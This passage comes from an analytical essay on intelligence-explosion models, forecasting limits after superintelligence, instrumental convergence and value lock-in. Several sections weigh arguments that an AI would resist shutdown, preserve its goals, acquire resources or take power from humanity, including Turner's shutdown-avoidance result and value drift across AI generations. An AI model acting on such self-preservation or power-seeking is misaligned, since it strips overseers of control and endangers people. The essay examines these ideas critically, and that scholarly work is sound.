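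He also points out that these models usually define A as efficiency, which avoids having to measure intelligence. They therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor at a fixed level of ability, which is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to his strong superhumanity.

### Does r exceed 1?

The case for a blow-up, or for the very fast growth that replaces it, depends on the value of r. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that systems able to automate all of AI development could set off a runaway loop without more chips. Chan and colleagues' central value for r, 1.386, supports this view, but the range from 0.727 to 2.094 includes both processes that fizzle out and processes that explode.

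Chan and colleagues drew partly on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, which the research group Epoch AI published in November 2025. Over the past decade, companies hired more researchers and gave them far more computing, so the historical record doesn't separate the two effects. If researchers and computing for experiments contribute equally to progress, and AI multiplied the researchers while the computing stayed fixed, λ would halve from 1.40 to 0.70, r would fall to 0.69, and there would be no explosion. An experiment could test this directly by giving some teams more computing and others more help from AI.

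Computing power need not stay fixed, however. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software from loops in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek analyzes networks of such loops, where advances in software speed up advances in hardware and vice versa. Two loops that would each fade on their own can sustain growth together, so a software r below 1 wouldn't rule out sustained growth. But chip production needs factories, and the time needed to build them would add to the delays that prevent a blow-up.

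Reports from inside AI companies don't yet give a value for r either. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for each human workday. This shows how heavily the company uses agents, but an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a researcher's. Computing power was also increasing, and people still directed the work.

### The break in pretraining loss

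If an explosion had begun, measures of AI progress should be accelerating, and one recently accelerated. That measure, pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a language model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

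*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A feedback loop could produce such a change, but so could several other things.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve a feedback loop. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, the company had failed to scale up pretraining during those years, and once it solved that problem, it could apply the accumulated ideas using computing power that was already available. If this explanation is right, progress should slow again when the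 backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop with r above 1 should make progress even faster. The data end too soon to show which is happening, and Li and colleagues' detection results suggest that a handful of models is a small sample for this test.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The difference was largely due to reinforcement learning. Conversely, two capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's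 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output when they work on a problem.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves of AI capabilities predicted data left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist looks at companies separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's trend was close to a straight line before and after. One step up at each company looks more like the adoption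 of a new training method than like a hyperbola, whose slope should keep rising.

None of this is strong evidence that r is below 1. The equation with E proportional to A describes fully automated research, but people still direct the work at AI companies. A feedback loop that would produce explosive growth once research is fully automated might have little visible effect while people are still part of it.

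### Hanson, Modis and Thorstad on growth that slows down

Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that the explosive models leave out how much harder the work becomes. An engineer who makes herself 1 percent smarter, then uses her new ability to do it again sooner, would become infinitely smart only if the next 1 percent were no harder than the last. Hanson pointed out that schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and that the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because the design problems got harder too. He also argued that cheaper thinking would raise the world's output once, without permanently raising its growth rate.

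The current models include this difficulty as β. If AI does the research, each rise in output can also contribute to the next, and r determines whether successive gains grow or shrink. The history of engineering is a weaker guide here than it seems, because engineers remained a fixed part of the process while their tools improved. Still, Hanson's objection shows why nobody can assume that r exceeds 1 just because smarter machines design better machines.

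Thorstad gives data for this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's Law going rose eighteenfold. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and he argues that AI researchers would also find new discoveries increasingly hard to make.

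The figures for chips are weaker evidence against the explosive models than they seem. Transistor counts that double every two years double about 21.5 times in 43 years, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Ideas got much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of transistors, so r is about 5, far above 1. If better chips had automatically produced more chip researchers, with no factories to build, this record would have implied an explosion.

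Thorstad has a better reply to this than to the original models. He points out that transistors are not intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains. If each doubling of A adds only the same amount of ability, hyperbolic growth in A does not make intelligence grow hyperbolically, though intelligence still accelerates for a while. In month 16 of the earlier example, A has doubled 12 times, compared with 3.6 times under steady growth.

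Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Training runs, physical experiments and energy supplies could all be bottlenecks of this kind. This argument agrees with the results about delays and with Max More's expectation of a Surge. It is a good argument against growth reaching infinity, but a process that ran ten times as fast would still fit a decade of AI research into a year.

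Theodore Modis, whom Thorstad cites, warns that rapid growth often levels off into an S-curve, as world population is doing. The United Nations projected in 2019 that population would flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord accepts that AI would level off too, but replies that a hyperbola can be a good model of the steep part. The outcome then depends on the height of the ceiling, which can't be determined from the early part of the curve. In the earlier example, a ceiling at ten times the starting quality would end the growth after about ten months, with software that people could probably get used to. With a ceiling at a million times, growth would last less than seven months longer.

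Thorstad argues that sustained growth through many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and that those who make it have not supplied the strong evidence it requires. He does not claim to have proved an explosion impossible. An estimate of r whose likely range extends well below 1 does not meet that standard of evidence. But a brief acceleration that made AI software a hundred times as efficient would require much less of the model to be true, and it could still upset most plans based on steady growth.

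## Whether faster invention shortens the span that can be forecast

The future could become hard to foresee even if nothing became more intelligent than humans. People might make discoveries that nobody can now anticipate, or make them so quickly that forecasts go out of date before anyone can use them. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that future discoveries make the course of history unpredictable for logical reasons. He was arguing against "historicism", his name for theories, such as Karl Marx's, that claim to find laws of history and use them to predict what must come next.

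### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that we cannot predict the course of history, and that historians can never have a theory that forecasts events as physics does.

The influence of knowledge on history is hard to dispute. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to cause mass starvation. Malthus couldn't account for what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

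The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge needs more defense. Popper's short argument is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a longer argument from his preface, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. To get them early, it would have to do the work that produces them, and then it would already have them. Popper thought this also applied to whole societies, so it would apply to a society of superintelligences. An outsider who knows more could still predict someone else's discoveries, as a teacher can often predict what a student will work out next week.

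In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre used the wheel to illustrate why some inventions can't be predicted. If someone in the Stone Age predicts the wheel and a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe one, and has then invented it. MacIntyre called such inventions "radical conceptual innovation". *Secular Stories Part 3*, published by The North American Anglican, lists three other sources of unpredictability that he found in human affairs: people can't predict some of their own future decisions, social life resembles a game in which an unlikely player may win, and trivial accidents can change the outcome of great events. Yet he thought that much of life was still predictable. *After Virtue, 3rd edition: Outline and Commentary* lists the things people do on a schedule, statistical regularities, and the normal workings of nature and society.

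### Discoveries, dates and rates

A forecaster can often say what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set. MacIntyre's forecaster could likewise have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Vinge made this kind of prediction in 1983. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he was more confident that the singularity would come than about the technical process that would bring it about, which he said nobody could yet predict.

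The main objection in Mises Wire is that Popper's short argument is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then of course nobody knows it now. This doesn't show that any such knowledge will exist. A professor could similarly tell his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody knows the answers to questions they can't answer, but the exam may not contain any such questions. The objection weakens Popper's claim to have a logical proof more than it weakens his conclusion, since the article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will almost certainly influence history.

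Popper's argument also does not count against forecasts of dates and rates. Moore's Law gave a good idea of how many transistors a chip would hold in ten years, although nobody knew exactly how engineers would fit them in. Forecasts like this can fail for other reasons. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining in the early 1900s and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who prefers S-curves, expected internet use to level off at about 72 percent, but it had reached about 92 percent in the United States by 2025 and was still rising.

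Popper said that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction. He accepted, for instance, that economists can predict what will happen under certain conditions. He was arguing against forecasts of whole historical epochs, and a forecast of the world after superintelligence looks very much like one.

However, the argument applies equally to every age, with or without superintelligence. People in 1500, for example, couldn't know the discoveries of the following century. A limit that has always existed can't support the weak unpredictability claim, which compares the future with the past, unless discoveries will also come faster.

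### Five years of progress in six months

Suppose that forecasts about technology are useful for five years, because by then people have invented enough to make them obsolete. If research becomes ten times as fast, people will invent as much in six months, and forecasts will be useful for only that long. In general, if forecasts are useful for K years at today's rate of progress, they will be useful for K/s years when research is s times as fast.

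If research keeps accelerating, the span that can be forecast keeps shrinking. If research doubled in speed every year, for example, a forecast made today could reach 26 months ahead, one made a year from now could reach 17 months, and one made in five years could reach less than two months. The span would never reach zero under this exponential growth, but under hyperbolic growth it would reach zero at the blow-up date.

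By the same calculation, slower progress would lengthen the span that can be forecast. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years because ideas are getting harder to find. If research effort stayed constant, progress after 13 years would be half as fast, and a forecast that now holds for five years would hold for ten. Whether the span shrinks or grows therefore depends on whether AI adds to research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

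People can foresee as many inventions as before, since K is the same, but those inventions arrive in fewer years. The shorter span matters because many human plans can't be hurried. If research went ten times as fast, a child would live through 120 years' worth of progress between starting school at six and leaving at eighteen, and parents choosing a school would have very little idea what the child should learn.

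The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's economic effects to ten years, partly because he doubted that anyone could forecast AI's effect on research productivity further ahead. If that limit depends only on how much research people do, making research ten times faster would shorten it to one year.

### What does not speed up with research

Faster research would speed up software and mathematics almost as much as research itself, because a new algorithm can take effect as soon as someone runs it. Physical goods would follow the pace of research much less closely because they take longer. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman says that "cycle times are much longer" for hardware than for AI research.

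If a power station takes one year to design and five to build, designing it ten times as fast shortens the project from 72 months to about 61. Anyone who knows which power stations are under construction can therefore say a good deal about the electricity supply a few years ahead, even while AI advances rapidly. Robots might eventually speed up construction too, once people have built them.

The date of an event can be easy to predict even if research changes everything that people care about by the time it happens. The next American presidential election will take place in November 2028 however fast research goes, because the law sets the date. If research went ten times faster, the result would be harder to predict, because a four-year term would contain 40 years of progress at today's pace, and voters might be arguing about things that no candidate had heard of when the term began.

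Social habits are somewhere in between. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how daily life "just kept going" after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, a milestone people had talked about for decades. But Anders Sandberg pointed out in 1998 that new technologies were spreading faster than earlier ones had. In Sweden, the mobile phone went from a rich person's toy to an ordinary possession in little more than a decade. A forecaster who relies on slow adoption therefore has to consider whether adoption will speed up.

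### Pinball and other chaotic systems

In some systems, even a superintelligence couldn't forecast very far ahead. Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for the research group AI Impacts in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between each pair of disks is 5 cm.

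Now compare two balls that approach a disk side by side, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles, which differ by at least d/R. A bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

L × 2d/R = 5d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five. If the error starts at the width of an atom, 10^−10 meters, twelve bounces increase it to 10^−10 × 5^12 meters, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

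Better measurement doesn't help much. Someone who knows the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimeter can predict about six bounces. Knowing it ten thousand times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds only about six more. Quantum mechanics then prevents further improvement, because measuring the position more precisely makes the ball's velocity less certain.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports similar results for an even simpler system, in which each new value of x is the square of the last one minus 1.9. If x is a position in meters that changes once a second, someone who knows the starting position to within 10^−10 meters can predict x for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times as accurate extends this to only 74 seconds. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, and the paper cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days,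 whatever instruments people or machines use.

An agent can often avoid the chaotic part of a system, so the paper goes too far in concluding that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they seldom have to predict where the disks will send it. Someone who can measure the ball again after every bounce also needs to predict only one bounce at a time. A superintelligence might likewise choose plans that don't depend on distant details and correct them as it goes.

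### Processes without a shortcut

Chaos makes forecasts fail because nobody can measure the starting point exactly, but computational irreducibility can make them fail even if someone knows it perfectly. Many calculations have a shortcut. For example, you can find the weekday a million days from now by dividing a million by seven instead of counting. The remainder is one, so the day falls one weekday later than today. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through them all.

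Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the term "computational irreducibility", studied simple programs that color a row of cells black or white according to the colors in the row above. For some of these programs, he found no quicker way to learn what a distant row looks like than to produce every row before it. If a society developed this way, a superintelligence could foresee its future only by running a complete simulation faster than the real events. The simulation would also have to include the superintelligence's own future discoveries, and Karl Popper argued that no predictor can scientifically predict its own future results.

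Forecasters usually get around both problems by predicting in less detail. A mechanic can predict the pressure in a tire without following every air molecule. In the example with x, one can be certain that x will always lie between −2 and 2. Such predictions are called coarse-grained, and a superintelligence may have little advantage in making them. The researchers found that a rough measurement was enough to establish the range of x, and that a more accurate one hardly improved the result.

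Coarse-grained forecasts depend on the underlying rules staying the same. We can expect July in Berlin to be warmer than January for centuries to come, because the Earth's tilt will hardly change. The rules that govern human affairs are not guaranteed to be as stable. Someone who had recorded the human population for ten thousand years before farming began might have forecast a fairly narrow range, and farming would have taken the population far outside it. Forecasters need some reason to think that inventions they can't foresee won't take a quantity outside its old range, and a long historical record often doesn't provide one, though the laws of physics can.

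### A wall or a fog

Vinge described the limit on prediction as an opaque wall. Robin Hanson saw no sharp boundary and thought our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has.

In pinball, a steady loss of accuracy can look like a sudden limit on prediction. The error in a forecast of the ball's position grows fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, it is still only 0.2 mm after nine bounces, but it reaches about 1 mm after ten, 5 mm after eleven and 24 mm after twelve. A player who has had excellent forecasts for nine bounces therefore finds them worthless three bounces later.

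Different questions about the future would become unpredictable at different times. Forecasts of software might fail within months and forecasts of electricity supply within several years, while forecasts of the Earth's orbit might hold for millions of years. The future as a whole would therefore become unpredictable gradually, even if each question had a fairly sharp limit. For everything to become unpredictable at about the same time, as Vinge's wall suggests, all of it would have to depend on the same fast research. Construction times and fixed election dates are evidence against this, at least for the first few years.

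Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 discussion, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands. He thought most people had never understood how civilization was developing, so for them the singularity had already arrived. The future would look about equally confusing to them however fast it changed. He also thought research organizations might build better and better models of the whole system and predict it more accurately than anyone had before.

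*Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, an email exchange from September 1998, contains a more extreme version of this idea. Michael Lorrey wrote that people would never reach the singularity, because they would become more intelligent as they approached it and so see further ahead. Den Otter replied that the emergence of superintelligence would be a real event on a fixed date. They were talking about different things, since superintelligence could still emerge even if the limit of what people can foresee kept receding.

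Lorrey's reasoning also requires foresight to improve as fast as progress accelerates. If research becomes ten times as fast and forecasters can anticipate ten times as much progress, K/s doesn't change and they can still see five years ahead. People whose foresight stayed the same could see only six months ahead. They could ask better forecasters, including AI systems, for help, but they would have to decide whether to trust forecasts they couldn't have made themselves.

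### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies can partly choose the pace of research that forecasters try to estimate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence can get, with safeguards required before each increase. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying the limits should be "relative to people". They could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human capabilities grew.

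On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. His company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and he said in future it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The proposed limit relative to people would keep AI systems from getting too far ahead of those who have to predict and understand them. The proposed speed limit would keep forecasts from going out of date as quickly, but wouldn't by itself stop AI from eventually far surpassing people.

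Anthropic's 14-day wait would probably have only a small effect on a true intelligence explosion. In Li and colleagues' model, any fixed delay prevents growth from reaching infinity. But if 14 days were the only delay and r were 1.386, the logarithm of software quality would still eventually double about every 30 days. Training and testing a new model already take longer than two weeks, so they would slow growth more than the wait would.

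Companies that want to enforce a limit also need a way to measure their models' capability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss or the closely related measure perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors how capable its models were, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

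Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that AI companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool, but thought that using it as the basis for a limit had drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would need to make up for.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress could continue under such a limit, mainly through the training that follows pretraining. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best ones did overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If this also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A forecast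 that would otherwise have lasted 6 months would then last about 11.5 months, or 8 to 17 months across the confidence interval.

An agreed limit would also help with forecasting, because if every company kept to it, people would know roughly how capable AI could become before the next step, though not when that step would come. Companies are more likely to agree to a limit if they believe warnings about what will happen without one, and such warnings can prevent the events they describe. McDonough argues that Marx accidentally prevented the revolution he predicted, because capitalists could read his predictions and change their practices. If a warning about superintelligence led companies to slow down in time, it might later look like a failed prediction.

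## What could still be predicted after superintelligence

Physics and mathematics might provide a forecast that refutes the strong unpredictability claim, because a superintelligence would have to obey the same laws as everyone else. Some people in the 1990s thought that everything those laws allow would become possible after the singularity, and so saw no point in thinking about it further. Michael Nielsen called this the "Defeatist Hypothesis" and replied in 1998 that people didn't yet know very well what the laws allow, so they still had much to find out.

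### Physical and mathematical limits

According to special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has observed such a message, and physicists have theoretical reasons to doubt that one could exist, so Nielsen thought faster-than-light communication was very probably impossible. This isn't a proof, because ruling out messages into the past requires an assumption about cause and effect in addition to relativity.

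Quantum cloning is a stricter case. In 1982, two groups of researchers noticed that under quantum mechanics nobody can build a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Suppose that a machine could copy the states |0⟩ and |1⟩, turning them into |00⟩ and |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if someone put in the combined state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, the machine would have to produce the same combination of its two outputs:

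(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

But two separate copies of the combined state would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2,

which is a different state, so the machine has failed to make a copy. Physicists had known the facts behind this proof since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people might discover many more limits on a superintelligence without learning any new physics.

Some limits come from mathematics alone. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, you receive a short description of an enormous logic circuit and have to work out its output. If each part of the circuit has a 100-bit label, there can be 2^100 parts, and a computer that evaluated a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Mathematicians have proved that the time an ordinary computer needs for the hardest cases grows exponentially, whatever method it uses. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covered quantum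 computers, but in 1998 nobody had proved that. The cases a superintelligence cares about might also all be easy.

A mathematical proof holds for any mind, and a result like the no-cloning theorem is as reliable as the physical theory behind it. Assumed limits are much less reliable. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of these until October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations found by their AI systems. If the main evidence for a limit is that less intelligent minds have failed to get around it, that evidence is a poor guide to what a more intelligent mind could do.

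Current physics might be wrong too. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the abilities of people in the twentieth, and that we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. He also quotes the counterargument that if undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have reached us. This is weak evidence against such physics, since there may be no aliens nearby.

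If signals can't travel faster than light, that limits how a superintelligence could organize itself. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a question sent there from Earth couldn't get an answer in less than about eight and a half years. Any civilization that occupied both places would have to let each half handle its own emergencies.

### What agents with different goals would have in common

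We can use physical limits to predict only what a superintelligence couldn't do. Instrumental convergence is supposed to let us predict some of what it would do, even if nobody knew its goals. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people find a giant alien machine. If it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

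The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed such shared aims in 2008, and Bostrom did so in 2012. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes Omohundro's list as self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources, economic rationality, and keeping one's goals unchanged, and Bostrom's as similar but including better technology. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire more resources, because it could then calculate more digits.

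Bostrom argued that these means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this inference. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict that a superintelligence would take power from humanity, one has to show that it would want power enough to accept humanity losing it, which doesn't follow from power being useful.

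Mathematical work by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) seems to offer stronger support. Suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goals rank the ten outcomes in random order, one of the nine has a 90 percent chance of ranking first, so the agent will usually stay on. But developers don't choose goals at random, and a system they have trained to accept shutdown may well rank that outcome first. The percentage also depends on how one counts outcomes. Treating the nine as variations on a single outcome would reduce it to 50 percent.

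Thorstad thinks that better systems are also less likely to have extreme goals. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal for months without anyone asking it about ethics.

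Another criticism concerns the picture of an agent with one overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI obsessed with making paperclips could never list everything that might get in its way, such as hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. Even a computer made from every particle in the universe couldn't search all the possibilities. That is true, but an agent doesn't need a complete list. People save money for emergencies they haven't thought of because money helps with many different kinds.

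Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would try to keep its goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would have some bias toward preserving them and toward leaving less to chance. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who gives up chess for music isn't failing to pursue a goal she has, because chess is no longer her goal. But if a chess player learned that a drug would make her lose interest in the game just before a tournament she badly wanted to win, she would have a good reason not to take it. An agent that foresees a change in its goals therefore seems more likely to resist it than one whose goals change without warning.

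Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is for a means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, then whether a means promotes it depends on the alternative. A billion dollars would help with most goals compared with having nothing, but an agent might have done better to work directly on its goal than to spend the time earning the money.

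Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much. Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. An army is more useful to an agent that wants territory, and a large telescope to one that wants to map the sky. The problem shrinks for an agent with a good chance of almost absolute power, since that would give it both the army and the telescope. Instrumental convergence may therefore be more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that could take over the world than the behavior of thousands of weaker ones.

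### Economics and selection

Robin Hanson used economics to predict what those many weaker agents might do. His 2008 essay "Economics of the Singularity" treats the arrival of intelligent machines as the next in a series of increases in the rate of economic growth. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 1,000 years after they began farming, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times as fast with farming, and about 67 times as fast again with industry. Another increase of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

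This is a forecast from only two earlier cases, and Hanson's confidence in it seems to have varied. The published essay begins by saying he expects a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he later called this a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, which said only that such a change "may" come and might be "just as dramatic". A commenter on his post thought that only the evolution of human thought was really comparable to AI, which would leave just one earlier case.

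Hanson then asks what ordinary economic theory implies about a world in which people can copy workers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), these workers are emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains that think and behave like the originals. Predicting their wages doesn't require predicting what any particular em will think or do. Suppose an em earns $10 an hour and the computer it runs on costs $1 an hour. Its owner can make another copy and earn $9 an hour from it. Other owners will do the same, and the growing supply of workers will push wages down until they barely cover the cost of the computer.

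The argument requires competing owners who are free to make copies. A government that limited copying, or a single company that owned every em, could keep wages higher. Because ems have human minds, Hanson can also draw on what social scientists know about people. A different kind of mind might respond similarly to prices but organize its private life in ways he couldn't foresee. Vernor Vinge praised the 2008 essay for avoiding "much of the distracting weirdness" of the singularity, though he thought some of it appeared toward the end.

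We can also use selection to predict some things about very strange minds, as long as they compete and pass on their traits. Suppose 1 percent of a population wants to expand and grows by 2 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 1 percent. After 1,000 years, those who want to expand will make up more than 99 percent of the population. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes such selection as one of two ways values might eventually stop changing. The other is for a single power to take over and impose its own values.

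In 1998, Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some behavior predictable if there were many independent, competing agents, but he suspected that there might not be. If one agent controlled everything, competition wouldn't force it to be efficient or to expand, so forecasters would have to know what it valued to predict its behavior.

### The track hypothesis

Bostrom thought that predicting the long-term future might only require working out the values of those who shape it. A superintelligence with very advanced technology could make the world match its values. People might be able to find out what those values would be, because they should be able to influence them when they create the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them.

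He called this the track hypothesis. There may be only a few values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favors. Once events start along the track toward an attractor, they continue until they reach it, and superintelligences rearrange the matter in the regions they have colonized to suit that value. Someone who knew the possible tracks but not which one the world would take could still rule out most imaginable futures.

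The hypothesis depends on the creators giving the superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might mistakenly give it the wrong ones, but he thought this would take a serious error. That looks optimistic for systems that pick up their goals in training. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that AI systems already help to develop their successors. Reliably steering the behavior of one system is hard, and doing so in a way that lasts through many generations is probably even harder. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing on its values intact, those values would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations.

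Bostrom also assumed that a superintelligence wouldn't change its most fundamental values. He thought the idea of a machine that outgrows its purpose and revolts came from human psychology. He may be right about revolt, but a system's values could also change slowly as it learned, without the system ever deciding to abandon them.

The number of tracks might also be large. Few people want to maximize only one thing. Someone who values freedom, family, fairness and natural beauty has to decide how much of one to give up for another, and each answer leads to a different world. Several groups of creators might also reach a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. Bostrom's hypothesis works best if a few people with simple values control the first superintelligence.

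### Lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make values and institutions last far longer than they ever have. They define a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. If they are right, the far future could be easier to predict after superintelligence arrives than it is now.

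Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, retells their main argument. A dominant power that wanted to enforce a constitution forever could train an AI system to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then put the system in charge of the police and the army. It could also store copies in many places. If later versions seemed to be drifting from their purpose, officials could load an original copy and ask it to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the United States Constitution.

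The copies could make accidental loss very unlikely. If each of ten copies had a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, and the losses were independent, the chance of losing all ten that year would be one in 100 billion billion. The copies would not protect against a mistake in the original training, because every copy would contain it.

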